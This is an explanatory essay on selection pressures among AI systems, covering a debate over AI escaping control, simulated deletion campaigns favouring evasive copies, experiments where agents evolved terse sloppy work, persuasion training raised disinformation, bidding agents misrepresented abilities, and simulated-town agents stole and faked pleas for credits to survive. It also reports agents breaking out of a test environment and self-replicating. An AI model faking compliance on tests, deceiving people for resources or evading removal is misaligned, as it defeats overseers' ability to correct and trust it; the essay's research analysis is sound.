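The main objection to the comparison with domestication is that farmers bred animals for traits that don't help them escape, such as milk in cows and wool in sheep. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the PNAS paper, warns that breeding AIs for intelligence, by contrast, will make them better at deceiving people and escaping control.

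How serious this is depends on how strongly capability and compliance are linked and on whether developers select for both. Suppose more capable models tend to be less compliant, with a correlation of −0.3, and a developer again keeps the best tenth of many candidates. The table shows how the chosen models differ from the average candidate, in standard deviations.

| What the developer selects for | Capability | Compliance |
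|---|---|---|
| Capability only | +1.75 | −0.53 |
| Both, with compliance given 0.3 times the weight | +1.67 | 0 |
| Both equally | +1.04 | +1.04 |
| Compliance only | −0.53 | +1.75 |

Compliance falls if the developer ignores it, but keeping it steady reduces the gain in capability by only about 5%. A developer under heavy competitive pressure might therefore still be willing to do so. Increasing compliance as much as capability would reduce the gain by about 40%. This assumes that the developer can measure compliance. If capable models can fake it in tests, the results in the second row could become more like those in the first.

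Boudry objects that chess programs now far surpass the best human players but have not become harder to control. This shows that capability can rise without loss of control. However, skill at chess is useful only for playing chess, while skill at writing software and persuading people would also help an agent escape.

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism in July 2026, together with an answer. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour, which limits how well tests can find rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails catastrophically in one task in a million, a test of 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding no such failure. If the model then handled a billion tasks a day, it would fail about a thousand times daily.

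They also cite studies in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions and copied themselves onto other machines by exploiting security flaws. They claim only that these abilities could allow an ecosystem to form, not that evolution produced them. Given the stakes, they want regulation before the danger becomes obvious.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. He rejects a general appeal to precaution, which in his view has caused harm by delaying nuclear power and vaccines, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also thinks language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody, whereas a moth with misleading wing markings leaves more offspring if it fools predators.

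His last point holds for a model whose answers have no effect on later versions, but not when developers use a model's test results to decide whether to release it, or train its successor on users' ratings. In that situation, which Harris modelled, deception can help a model spread much as the moth's markings help the moth spread.

One reader replied to Boudry that agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Such an escape shows capability, but selection would also require copies that kept running, differed from one another and passed on their differences.

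### Why attempts at control can select for escape

If AIs did start to spread on their own, removing them would favour those hardest to remove. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, and says that any imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that enable escape.

Suppose a million unauthorized copies of an AI are running, and defenders delete 99% of them each week. Each survivor then multiplies into ten, so the population shrinks by 90% a week. But one of the original million copies is a variant that escapes deletion half the time, so its descendants multiply fivefold each week on average. After four weeks, there are about 100 ordinary copies left and 625 of the variant. Without such a variant, the defenders would have eliminated nearly every copy within six weeks. Fast, thorough removal can therefore work if it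 finishes before a variant that evades it appears.

Müller and his co-authors conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralized and complete. Boudry agrees that feral AIs would be hard to eradicate, but he expects a continuing arms race, like that between computer viruses and antivirus software. Obedient AIs would help hunt the feral ones. Another of his readers noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and rarely bite people, because they inherit traits from domesticated ancestors. Feral AIs might likewise start out fairly docile, but their docility would not last if docile copies were easier to delete.

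Selection without people would not always favour intelligence either. A feral AI would still have to earn, steal or be given compute. A model that needed a rack of expensive chips would have far fewer places to run than a simple one that fitted on a laptop. An example from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research is the rabies virus, which manipulates much more intelligent hosts.

### Harm without selfishness

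Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Several dangers raised in the debate over domestication do not depend on selfishness. A weapon that obeys its owner perfectly can kill on a large scale, and an AI can flatter its users without any tendency to preserve itself. Boudry compares AIs designed to hold people's attention with cigarettes, which tobacco companies made as addictive as they could. In each case, selection would favour whatever disposition suits the buyer, and that disposition would harm somebody.

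Competition can also favour agents that do well against other agents. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh point out that competition among firms shapes which types of agent developers build and sell. Suppose firms use AI agents to negotiate how to split deals worth $10 each. Two accommodating agents split the money equally. A tough agent gets $8 and leaves an accommodating one $2, but two tough agents usually fail to agree and earn only $1 each on average. If firms keep switching to whichever type earns more, three quarters of agents will end up tough. The average agent will then earn $2.75, rather than the $5 it would earn if all agents were accommodating, even though every firm chose its agent deliberately.

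An agent may also spread because it works well with others. Suppose two agents from the same developer earn $6 each per deal, because they share methods, while agents from different developers earn $4 each. A more capable agent from a new developer enters the market and earns 20% more than an established agent would in the same deal. With 5% of the market, it earns $4.92 per deal on average, while the established agent earns $5.90. Firms that choose by earnings will stay with the established agent unless the newcomer reaches about 27% of the market, after which it will take over.

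## Experiments with competing populations of language-model agents

The outcomes in those negotiation examples follow from the assumed earnings. Experiments with language models can show how a population changes when nobody has decided in advance what the winners will be like. Selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal success, and most experiments so far lack at least one of these. Pilgrim and colleagues included all three in the market they described in October 2026, where agents differed only in their instructions.

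### A market where only the instructions differed

All twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, with its extended reasoning mode switched off. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and could write out its steps before submitting an answer.

Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 units for each wrong answer but let them write as much as they liked. The other did not fine errors but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and was replaced by a child of one of the five agents with the highest profit per round.

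Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rewrote the instructions and was told only to vary them. The experimenters never told the agents or the rewriter what the market paid for. The agents got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't work out how to stay in business.

To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its sums right in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. The average agent at the start got 37% right and wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so in either market it lost roughly 210 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

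A third population had no money. Each round, the experimenters replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of agents also chosen at random. The table shows averages over ten runs of each kind of population.

| | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left | Final agents from the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
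| Market that charged for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Random removals | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

In the market that fined errors, the surviving instructions told agents to work step by step and check their calculations. In the market that charged for tokens, one surviving agent's instructions included "You are a silent calculator", and others forbade showing any working.

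The second market charged agents for tokens, which removed their written working. Accuracy also collapsed, although the market did not penalize it directly, because token use and accuracy are correlated traits (the correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents).

This setup resembles a world in which everyone can copy the best mind. Every agent had the same underlying ability, but the populations still diverged within 25 rounds because agents differed in how much effort they put into an answer. In the market that charged for tokens, the final agents were much worse at arithmetic than the founders. Competition between equally able minds can therefore lower the quality of their work if customers don't pay for quality.

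The experiment shows that selection can act on dispositions when ability is equal, but the disposition that evolved was a work habit. Agents couldn't save their earnings, refuse to be copied or choose how many copies to make, so the experiment doesn't test the preferences that Hanson and Shulman expect to spread.

Selection was also incomplete when the experiment ended. Agents in the second market averaged 160 tokens per answer and were losing about 60 units a round. In the market that fined errors, the average agent was making a profit of 70.

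In eight of the second market's ten runs, all the final agents also descended from a single founder, which never happened with random removals. Faster turnover can't explain the difference, since both populations replaced about two agents a round. The rule for choosing parents might explain part of it, because if only the five most profitable agents can leave copies, the number of lineages will shrink quickly even when profits are mostly luck.

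### How much of the change was selection

Selection does not explain the whole rise in accuracy from 37% to 94%, because accuracy also rose to 67% in the third population, where agents' survival did not depend on their answers. The rewriter may tend to make instructions more elaborate, which leads agents to show more of their working. In the Price equation, this would be a change in transmission rather than selection.

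The rise to 67% was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.117). If the rise was real, it accounts for about half of the improvement in the market that fined errors. It also means that selection had to counteract the rewriter's effect in the other market, where final accuracy was 57 percentage points lower than with random removals.

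Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the third population's, as did final token use in the market that charged for tokens. Token use was higher too in the market that fined errors, at 443 compared with 383, but that difference could be due to chance.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an earlier experiment, had no such comparison. It studied whether agents would learn to be generous over ten generations. (Hughes is Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind, not the bioethicist James Hughes.) Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in changing pairs for twelve rounds. One agent in each pair could give any part of its resources to the other, which received twice that amount. Agents would finish with 10 units each if nobody gave anything, and with 30,720 on average if everyone always gave everything.

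No two agents met more than once, so an agent could benefit from generosity only through its reputation. Before giving, an agent saw how the recipient had treated its previous partner, and how that partner had treated the one before, up to three steps back. The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies.

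Each model had five runs, and all agents in a run used the same model. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of their five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Small initial differences seem to have mattered a great deal, although five runs are too few to establish a threshold. Agents using Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement over the generations, and agents using GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs.

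The experimenters then let agents spend resources to reduce each other's. Claude agents used this punishment in less than 0.1% of encounters and ended up richer than without the option, while Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up much poorer.

Within a run, only strategies varied, so any selection acted on dispositions. Newcomers inherited strategies loosely, each combining the advice of six survivors instead of copying one parent. Differences between the models are harder to interpret, because Claude agents may have been more willing to cooperate or better at inventing rules that rewarded cooperation. One tenth-generation strategy gave different weights to three past donations and reduced gifts to anyone who had recently given less than 24%.

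Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that cooperation could have risen or fallen because of how each model rewrites advice, regardless of which agents survived. Newcomers running on Claude were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while newcomers on GPT-4o were often less generous. Selection probably contributed too, since it favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run but in only two of the best GPT-4o run. A comparison population with randomly chosen survivors would have shown how much. Pilgrim and colleagues introduced that comparison two years later, but for arithmetic rather than generosity.

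Newer models may also behave differently. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, 2025) reproduced a related study of cooperation between language-model agents and found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to which current models would cooperate, though they still show that a population's starting point can affect where it ends up.

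The arithmetic experiment is recent, and it used only one model and one kind of task. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot, and they chose five-digit numbers so that accuracy could rise or fall. An agent with a calculator could have been both brief and correct, so penalizing token use might not have reduced accuracy.

The agents also never interacted. They couldn't undercut each other's prices, trade or collude, and the payment for an answer stayed the same however many good agents there were. Pilgrim and colleagues note that language-model agents have coordinated their prices in markets where they do interact, as in a 2026 experiment by Tian in which another model wrote strategic guidance for the two sellers.

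### What buyers leave unchecked

The market that charged for tokens paid as much for wrong answers as for right ones, which few real customers would knowingly do. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market that priced both accuracy and tokens, but their averages suggest how much checking such a market would need. Suppose an answer sells for 600 units, customers refuse to pay for any error they find, and agents pay 1 unit per token. The table compares two agents, one like the average survivor of the market that fined errors and one like the average survivor of the market that charged for tokens.

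| Share of answers that customers check | Profit of the careful agent | Profit of the terse agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 157 | 440 |
| 25% | 148 | 305 |
| 50% | 139 | 170 |
| 75% | 130 | 35 |
| All | 121 | −100 |

The careful agent earns more than the terse agent only if customers check more than about 56% of answers. If they check half, the terse agent still earns more, although nine in ten of its answers are wrong. A higher price for answers would lower that threshold, because the cost of tokens would matter less.

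Customers can also reward the wrong quality even when they look at everything. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each, and El and Zou trained the models to write more like the versions that most of the audience preferred. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

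The models trained with this variant beat their untrained originals in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests. They also produced more harmful content in nine out of ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. The table shows the percentage of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, detected each problem.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
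| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Several of the increases sound more dramatic as relative changes than as absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, or about three more false posts in every hundred. On the same task, Llama won more often while spreading less disinformation.

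The figures also cast doubt on whether the models won by misleading people. Human volunteers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But after training, only about one more pitch in 300 contained misrepresentation, far too few to produce that lead. Qwen's pitches also became more misleading but won hardly more often than before. Misrepresentation seems to have risen mostly as a side effect, much as accuracy fell when the arithmetic market charged for tokens.

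El and Zou compared each model before and after training. Training another copy of the original model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the harm came from the audience's preferences and how much from the training itself.

The audience chose between messages, and training adjusted one model to produce more of the preferred kind, so this also wasn't selection among a population of models. The trained model kept nearly everything from the original, but no model was eliminated or copied more than another. Training could change both the model's ability to persuade and its disposition to be honest. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding popularity can make a model less truthful, but weaker evidence about which models would spread in a competitive market.

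In an experiment by Ying and colleagues, which Pilgrim and colleagues describe, agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. The agents reflected on their experience and rewrote their own instructions, so the deception developed within individual agents, without selection between them.

Eicher simulated selection over many generations, but used numbers rather than language models. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs, and models with higher scores on an alignment test are more likely to leave descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

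If test scores are unrelated to real value, about a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start, and selection raises the share to around 35%. If the test measures real value perfectly, deceptive beliefs disappear. In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from three groups, with the harmful but high-scoring group making up 10% of the total. The final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%, but the starting share was already above 10% because some beliefs in the neutral group also happened to be slightly harmful and score well.

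When descendants inherit their parents' beliefs exactly, selection can act only on the combinations already present. Mutation adds new combinations, so scores can keep rising. Under strong selection, the average test score reached 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. Real value didn't improve with the scores, and was slightly negative under weak selection and slightly lower under strong selection.

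Eicher then tried ways to reduce deception:

- Making the evaluators gradually better at telling good beliefs from harmful ones reduced the deceptive share by 4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores.
- Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered real value when nothing else changed.
- Using both methods in a population with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 9 points and increased real value, with no significant loss in test scores.

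The simulation has true inheritance, and dispositions vary while ability plays no part. It can show what happens if tests are imperfect in a certain way, but not how imperfect real tests are or how faithfully real models pass on such beliefs. The best result also depends on evaluators continuing to improve, which may be the hardest part to achieve.

### When models of different ability compete

The experiments so far provide little evidence on whether a smarter mind displaces a less capable one. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by letting models compete for customers. They ranked seven models by their scores on the same 500 factual questions, then created ten simulated users with preferences among the available models. At every step, five users each asked a question, usually choosing a model they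 already preferred but occasionally trying another. Users became more likely to return to a model after a correct answer and less likely after a wrong one.

Six models competed for the first 100 steps, and a seventh joined for the next 100. In one version, the seventh model was Qwen3, which had the best benchmark score. In the other, it was DeepSeek V3.2, which scored in the middle. The table shows each model's share of questions.

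| | Benchmark score | Before Qwen3 joined | After Qwen3 joined | Before DeepSeek joined | After DeepSeek joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | – | 36.0% | 51.6% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 29.4% | 29.4% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 14.4% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 21.0% | 11.6% | – | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 13.8% | 4.4% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
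| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 12.8% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

Market share didn't simply follow ability. Llama and DeepSeek had almost identical scores, but before Qwen3 arrived DeepSeek answered nearly 50% more questions than Llama. GPT-OSS had the lowest score but attracted more users than Gemini in three of the four periods. Some of these differences are tiny. After Qwen3 joined, Gemini led GPT-OSS by a single question, or 0.2% of the total for a period.

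The most capable model, Qwen3, nevertheless took the largest share whenever it was present. Entering late did reduce its early share, which was 36% in its first 100 steps, compared with 52% when it was there from the start.

Kim and colleagues suggest that once one model dominates the market, a model of average ability has difficulty gaining a share proportional to its benchmark score. DeepSeek fell only slightly short of that share, however, with 12.0% instead of 13.2%. Llama, an established competitor of equal ability, fell to 4.6%.

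It is also hard to say how much the latecomers displaced the earlier models. Grok lost about two thirds of its share after Qwen3 joined, but it lost three quarters after the much weaker DeepSeek joined. Users were still learning which models answered correctly, so they would probably have left Grok anyway. A run with no newcomer would help separate the effect of this learning from the effect of a new competitor.

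In this simulation, the models varied in ability, and their dispositions mattered only if they affected the correctness of answers. The models had no descendants, paid no upkeep and could not go bankrupt. The results support the prediction that a better model will take much of the work, but they don't show whether a model with a 2.4% share would survive, because that depends on its costs.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns built by the company Emergence AI, each with ten agents, for up to fifteen days. Each agent had a role, such as scientist or explorer, and more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking and voting. Agents constantly lost energy, needed credits to restore it, and died if it ran out. The towns' rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

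Four of the five towns each ran on a single model. All ten agents survived in both the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town, which had no recorded crimes, and the Gemini 3 Flash town, which had 683 according to Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 crimes and were all dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but they neglected the actions needed to stay alive and died within a week. In the fifth town, which mixed the four models, three of ten agents survived.

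Survival evidently didn't depend on good behaviour. But the models differed in both ability and disposition, so we can't tell from the towns which of the two determined who survived. The instructions may also have encouraged trouble. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, while noting that violence was a crime, and they told the agent acting as conflict mediator to *create* conflict.

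Emergence AI ran each kind of town several times and describes the overall pattern as consistent, but the published figures come from one run of each. The company makes no causal claims about the models, and it used cheaper models rather than each developer's best.

The mixed town suggests that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours. Rule-breaking made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions when they lived only with each other, but 0.4% in the mixed town. The announcement highlights the opposite effect, reporting that peaceful Claude agents turned to theft and intimidation among other models. But Akkil and colleagues' breakdown lists only three crimes in the Claude agents' 8,168 actions, all by one agent whose role was to take risks, which is weak evidence that the Claude agents had learned bad habits. The totals are also uncertain, since the announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed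 town and the breakdown adds up to 237.

No agents reproduced in any of the towns. Agents could vote to create new residents, and the mixed town approved one called Lux, but it never appeared. Deaths changed the mix of agents, but the survivors had no descendants, so no trait could spread by inheritance.

False pleas for credits might have spread if surviving agents had left copies. Some agents told others that they had no credits and would soon shut down, when the town's records showed that they had credits left. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town, more than in any other. The Grok town had four, but its agents lived so briefly that the rate per agent per day was about the same. A false plea could bring in credits that kept an agent alive, and it wasn't counted as a crime. In a town that removed only thieves, arsonists and violent agents, such pleas could become more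 common while recorded crime stayed at zero.

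## What happens to older models in the AI market

The agents in Emergence AI's towns needed credits to stay alive, but commercial AI models have no money of their own. When a customer pays for an answer, the money goes to the company that runs the model, so the model can't save it, spend it on upkeep or pay for a copy of itself. Buyers decide which models get work and developers decide which ones stay available, so today's market is closer to the breeder scenarios than to Hanson's economy of self-supporting ems.

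Sales data therefore can't show whether thrifty minds, or minds eager to copy themselves, would spread, but they can show how quickly buyers leave an older model for a more capable one. In the simulated marketplace, users tended to return to models that had answered correctly. Price, speed, habit and tone also influence real buyers.

### How quickly buyers change models

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through a single account. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter's figures with records of what business customers used on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026.

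During 2025 the number of models that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651. In December, the ten most popular models handled about 60% of all tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September and none in February, when none of them had been released. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a leader early in the year, had a negligible share by the end. The top model usually kept its position for only a few months.

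From September to December, the odds that a token went to one of these ten models rose by a factor of 3.5. That is a growth advantage of about 0.42 a month, enough to go from 1% to 99% of the market in under two years. But this calculation exaggerates the advantage of being new, because it includes only models that had succeeded by December and leaves out the new models that failed. Newer models also kept arriving before any one model could gain that much of the market.

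An older model can lose market share even if its use doesn't fall. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day between January and April 2025. A model whose use stayed the same would have lost about four fifths of its share. Models also lost popularity much faster than developers withdrew them from sale, and Demirer and colleagues note that fewer had been withdrawn than one might expect.

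### The falling price of ability

Demirer and colleagues also tracked the cheapest model at each level of ability, using a score that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. The price of a model comparable to GPT-4, the best available in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, halving every ten weeks on average. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, reports that a quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That index covers the whole market, whereas the thousandfold fall is for the cheapest model at one fixed level of ability.

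According to the 2026 article, prices fell because better model design lets newer models reach the same ability with less computation, hardware and the software that runs models have improved, and competition has increased. Only better model design directly makes a newer model more productive per unit of compute than an older one. Better hardware helps both old and new models, and competition mostly reduces sellers' profits. The fall in price therefore overstates how far older models have fallen behind in productivity.

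Older models, especially closed ones, often don't get cheaper when newer ones come out. Developers publish the weights of open models, so any company with suitable hardware can run them and sell the answers. Only the developer and its chosen partners can sell access to a closed model, and most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale. In a typical week, sellers changed 1.8% of closed-model prices and 5.5% of open-model prices. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Farm horses became cheaper as tractors spread, which kept some of them in work, but an old closed model that costs as much as its successor appeals only to buyers who prefer it or haven't yet switched.

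GPT-4 still had customers in late 2025. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that customers paid about $34 per million tokens for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $2 per million and was used more than a thousand times as much. Some of GPT-4's remaining use probably comes from old software that nobody has updated. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that customers save GPT-4 for their most demanding tasks, but that seems unlikely, since far cheaper models had matched its ability.

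Most buyers responded to lower prices by moving to better models rather than by spending less per token. The average price OpenRouter customers paid stayed roughly level during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. The median ability score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. In December, however, 90% of tokens still went to models that scored about 0.6 or less, although the best model scored above 0.7.

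AI agents may make buyers more careful about price. The OECD brief notes that agents use far more tokens per task than a simple question does. If the price per token fell by 80% but an agent used ten times as many tokens, the task would cost twice as much as before.

### Whose users a new model attracts

A new model's users could have switched from its predecessor or a rival, or they could be new to using AI for that job. Fradkin compared the use of leading models before and after three releases in early 2025, and Demirer and colleagues later extended the comparison. The table shows what happened on OpenRouter.

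| New model | Change in the use of other models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as much use as the new model gained |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained, but kept many users |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No visible loss for rivals |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Growth levelled off for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model, with no sudden drop |
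| Grok Code Fast 1 | No visible loss for rivals, despite a very large share within a week |

When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, the previous one lost the most work, while rivals such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were hardly affected. Anthropic kept its customers, who moved from its older models to its newer ones, much as an em might lose her job to a younger copy of herself.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not especially capable, and it seems to have attracted new use. Grok Code Fast 1, from xAI, was free in Roo Code, a popular coding app, so its rapid rise is poor evidence of what buyers would have paid for.

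The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 had a more obvious effect on Azure, where customers had fewer models to choose from. The share of firms using each of the two previously most popular models dropped steeply.

These comparisons assume that nothing else important happened around each release. They are also better at detecting sudden switching than slower losses. If a rival's use grew by 10% in a month but would have grown by 20% without the new model, a graph might show no obvious harm.

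*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk 2026), a student paper, uses price changes to estimate which models compete most closely. If a closed model's price rises by 10%, the use of another closed model rises by about 1.3% on average, but the use of an open model rises by less than 0.1%. Likewise, if an open model's price rises, the use of other open models rises more than the use of closed ones. Because the prices of individual models hardly changed, Lisk had to group models into broader products, so the estimates don't apply to any one model. But they suggest that an old closed model is more likely to lose users to a new closed model than to a cheap open one.

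### Why no model wins every job

Different models led in different kinds of work. When Demirer and colleagues divided OpenRouter's traffic into twelve uses, Google's models led in just over half of them in late 2025. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, almost as soon as each came out. Many of them also switched to Grok Code Fast 1 after its release in late August. People who used AI for trivia or marketing had still not moved to the latest version of their favourite model.

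Models used for programming had an average ability score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for those used for translation. Translation customers paid only $0.17 per million input tokens. Yet translation was the most concentrated use, and the study's concentration index suggests that one developer handled close to 90% of it. So a developer can dominate a market with a model that isn't the most capable.

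The older mind in the earlier example was also relatively good at translation, but it needed as much hardware as the newer mind and couldn't earn enough to rent it. A small language model needs much less compute than a large one, so it can still be used for easy work that wouldn't justify running the large model.

Among Azure's customers, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to about 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave one model over 90% of their work. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the firms were mainly trying out the other models. An older model can therefore survive in the market as a whole even if each firm uses one model for nearly all its work.

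### Users who stay

To measure loyalty, Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by when they started using a model, then counted how many used it in each later month, including those who had stopped and come back. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using that model in the fifth month. People who started later were much less likely to stay.

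GPT-4o mini also had one unusually loyal group of users, who started in July 2024, the month it was released. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no such group, even though it was very popular. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and returned a few months later, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

Aubakirova and colleagues argue that AI models can show a "glass slipper" effect, named after Cinderella. In their account, no model can do certain jobs until a new one is good enough. That model's first users then build their software and habits around it, and have little reason to switch when other models catch up. If this account is right, an older model could keep work because it was the first to do the job, even after better models appeared.

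Alternatively, people who try a model in its first weeks may be more serious users than those who come later, many of whom may only be comparing it with newer models. The data can't separate the two explanations, because nobody assigned users to models at random.

Keeping 40% of users for five months means losing an average of about 17% of the remaining users each month. At that rate, 11% would be left after a year. The glass slipper theory predicts that losses will slow, but five months is too short to tell. The measure also counts users rather than how much they use the model, so a customer who moved 99% of their tasks to a newer model would still count as retained.

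The five researchers named on the study all worked for OpenRouter or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter makes money when customers want access to many models, and the study concludes that no single model can serve everyone. Independent economists found similar variety, but this commercial interest is a reason to be more cautious about the study's interpretation than about its counts.

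OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that it handles just under 1% of paid use through programming interfaces. OpenRouter doesn't cover consumer apps such as ChatGPT or models that people run on their own computers. Its customers, including many start-ups and programmers, chose a service that makes switching easy, so older models probably lose users more slowly elsewhere.

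### Why cheaper open models remain in the minority

Buyers care about more than price and ability, or open models would do much better. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost nearly 90% less than closed models with the same ability score. Yet their share of OpenRouter's traffic was only about 25% in January 2025. It rose to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December.

Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that were both more expensive and less capable than an open model available in the same week. In one example from summer 2025, the open model Qwen 235B scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Qwen also did better at coding and cost $0.18 per million tokens to GPT-4.1's $2.00, but customers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

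Nagle and Yue then calculated what would happen if every such customer switched to the better and cheaper open model. Average prices would fall by about 70%, and average test scores would rise by about 14%. Across the whole market, switching would have saved buyers about $24.8 billion in 2025. They based that total on the assumption that OpenRouter's customers resemble those in the rest of the market, which they call a very strong assumption.

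They list several reasons why customers might not switch:

- The tests may miss qualities that matter at work, such as reliability, safety and style.
- A firm may have adapted its instructions and software to one model's habits.
- Large developers can be held responsible when something goes wrong.
- Managers may feel safer choosing a famous name.
- Customers may not know about the alternatives, or may wrongly believe that an open model will expose their data.
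- Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which worries some buyers even if an American company runs them.

Nagle and Yue can't tell how much each reason matters, but other evidence helps. Programmers moved from one Claude model to the next almost immediately, so they were evidently paying attention to new releases and able to change models. For them, the main obstacle is probably switching to another developer or to an open model. Inattention better explains why people kept using GPT-4.

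Several of the closed models that lost this comparison were older ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Their customers could have gained from switching to newer closed models too, so they stayed for some reason other than price or measured ability. If the reason was a real difference in quality, it could protect older models for years, but if it was ignorance, the protection will end when buyers find out.

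### When a weaker model is the better buy

Firms may still use a less capable model if it is cheap enough. For example, a firm might choose an open model that completes 65% of its coding tasks over a closed model that completes 85% but costs ten times as much.

If each attempt costs $1 with the advanced model and $0.10 with the cheap one, a completed task costs $1.18 with the advanced model and $0.15 with the cheap one. The cheap model therefore completes nearly eight times as much work per dollar. But finding and repairing failures can be expensive. The table shows the average cost of a task including that expense.

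| Cost of each failure | Average cost with the advanced model | Average cost with the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | $0.10 |
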